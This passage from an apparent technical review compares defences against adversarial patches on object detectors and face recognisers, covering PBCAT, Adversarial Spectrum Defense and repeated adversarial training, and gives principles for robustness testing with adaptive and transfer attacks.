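PBCAT lowers clean AP by 0.8 points and more than doubles AP under AdvPatch. Its results on clothing are more impressive, because its training included no clothing patterns. Training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the global noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the sensitive squares raised it to 77.6.

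PBCAT appears more robust when it is tested with transferred patches. Li and colleagues used it to harden three detectors of different designs, then tested patches made on each against all three. The average AP was 75.4 when the surrogate and victim were different detectors and 64.0 when they were the same. They also report that under T-SEA patches, the ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 31.7 and the hardened one 90.9. Those patches were made on the ordinary detector, so the first score is a white-box result and the second a transfer result, and the whole difference can't be attributed to PBCAT.

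PBCAT has not been shown to work on YOLO detectors because it starts from an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for YOLO's custom networks. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary adversarial training on YOLOv8 after giving it a ResNet-50 backbone. The hardened detector had a clean AP of only 66, compared with 96 for a hardened Faster R-CNN, so operators who depend on YOLO could lose much more clean accuracy.

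### Combining a filter with a hardened detector

Zhang's team combine the two approaches in Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). ASD measures how sharply brightness changes at several scales and blurs the areas where the change is unusually strong, such as those with bold adversarial patterns. It then passes the image to a detector trained to resist the faint changes that blurring misses.

They designed three attacks specifically for this defence. The first follows the gradient through the whole system, the second also penalises sharp changes in brightness, and the third limits the pattern's contrast so that ASD won't detect it. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP under each attack, using AdvPatch.

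| Attack | ASD, ordinary detector | ASD, hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Penalty on sharp changes | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Limited contrast | 58.8 | 92.7 |

The low-contrast attack is by far the strongest against the ordinary detector and the weakest against the hardened one. A tester who tried only the direct attack on the ordinary detector would have overestimated its AP by 13 points. Even the lowest score in the right-hand column may be too high, because ASD decides what to blur with a hard threshold, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. The penalty that makes up for this was tried at only one setting, and a persistent attacker would try many. ASD also lowered the hardened detector's clean mAP on COCO from 37.4 to 34.9, a larger drop than the person-only scores suggest.

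### Does repeated hardening settle the contest?

When a patch beats a hardened detector, a natural response is to train the detector on that patch too. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (January 2026) studies several rounds of this cycle. The researchers made a patch for YOLOv10, hardened the detector against it, made a new patch for the hardened detector, and so on. They added either one or three patches per round and trained the detector on either the newest patches only or all patches so far.

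Clean AP fell only from 59 to 58, but hardening only partly restored the AP lost to new patches. In the simplest version, which used one new patch per round and no older ones, patches still lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. When the researchers used three patches but kept only the newest, detectors became less resistant to the older patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set largely prevented this. The researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

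The researchers also tested the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models from versions 9 to 12. Whether later-round patches transferred better depended on how the surrogate detector was trained, although the abstract reports better generalisation for later rounds. When the surrogate had trained on all earlier patches, later patches tended to transfer better to the 21 models, though unevenly. When it had trained only on the newest patches, second-round patches transferred much better than first-round ones, but transfer generally weakened after that. The researchers suggest that repeated hardening may make the surrogate's internal workings less like those of an ordinary model.

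This experiment shows that a hardened detector can be a useful surrogate, which a tester with only ordinary surrogates might overlook. None of the 21 models was hardened, so the experiment doesn't show whether hardening protects against transferred patches.

### What a good transfer score leaves open

The limits of a transfer test follow from what robustness means. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the victim handles image $x$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $\delta_{tr}$ be the perturbation made on the surrogate. Then

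$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} c(x+\delta)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[c(x+\delta_{tr})\big]$$

The victim's accuracy under the worst perturbation the budget allows can be no higher than its accuracy in the transfer test. Low accuracy in the test therefore proves that the system is vulnerable, but high accuracy is only an upper bound on its robustness, which may be far lower.

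An undefended model can score highly against examples made on a poor surrogate. Shapira and colleagues made DiffPrivate examples on convolutional recognisers and tried them on an undefended Swin Transformer, which still recognised 90% to 97% of the people. When they made the examples on the Swin Transformer itself, it recognised 49%. A useless defence added before the first test would therefore have appeared to work very well.

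Testing a defence properly therefore takes several further steps:

- **Attack the complete defended system with full access**, including any filter or patch remover. If one step blocks the gradient, the tester can treat it as leaving the image unchanged when working backwards, as Zhang's team did for JPEG compression. If a step is random, the tester can average the gradient over several runs.
- **Write more than one attack for the defence**, and report the lowest score for the system.
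- **Give the surrogate the same defence.** An attacker who guesses that a system uses PBCAT or StyleAT can train their own model that way, without any access to the victim.
- **Include kinds of attack that the defence did not train on**, such as clothing for a detector hardened with patches, or changes of age for a recogniser hardened with noise.
- **Use queries** if outsiders can see the system's scores or decisions.
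- **Measure the cost** on unaltered images at the threshold the system really uses, along with the extra processing time.

Transfer tests most closely match an attacker who can't query the system, and they are often the only option for a commercial service whose parameters are secret. They can also expose a faulty white-box test. Someone with full access could always submit the transferred examples, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker than a transfer attack with the same budget. If transferred examples fool a defended model more often than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed perturbations that work, and its score overstates the model's robustness. This can happen when the defence hides the gradient.

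Testing a system on a saved set of transferred examples also takes little effort and can show whether a software update has made the system weaker. The test works best if the developers don't tune their defences on the set, since a system can learn to handle 4,000 particular files without becoming any harder to attack.
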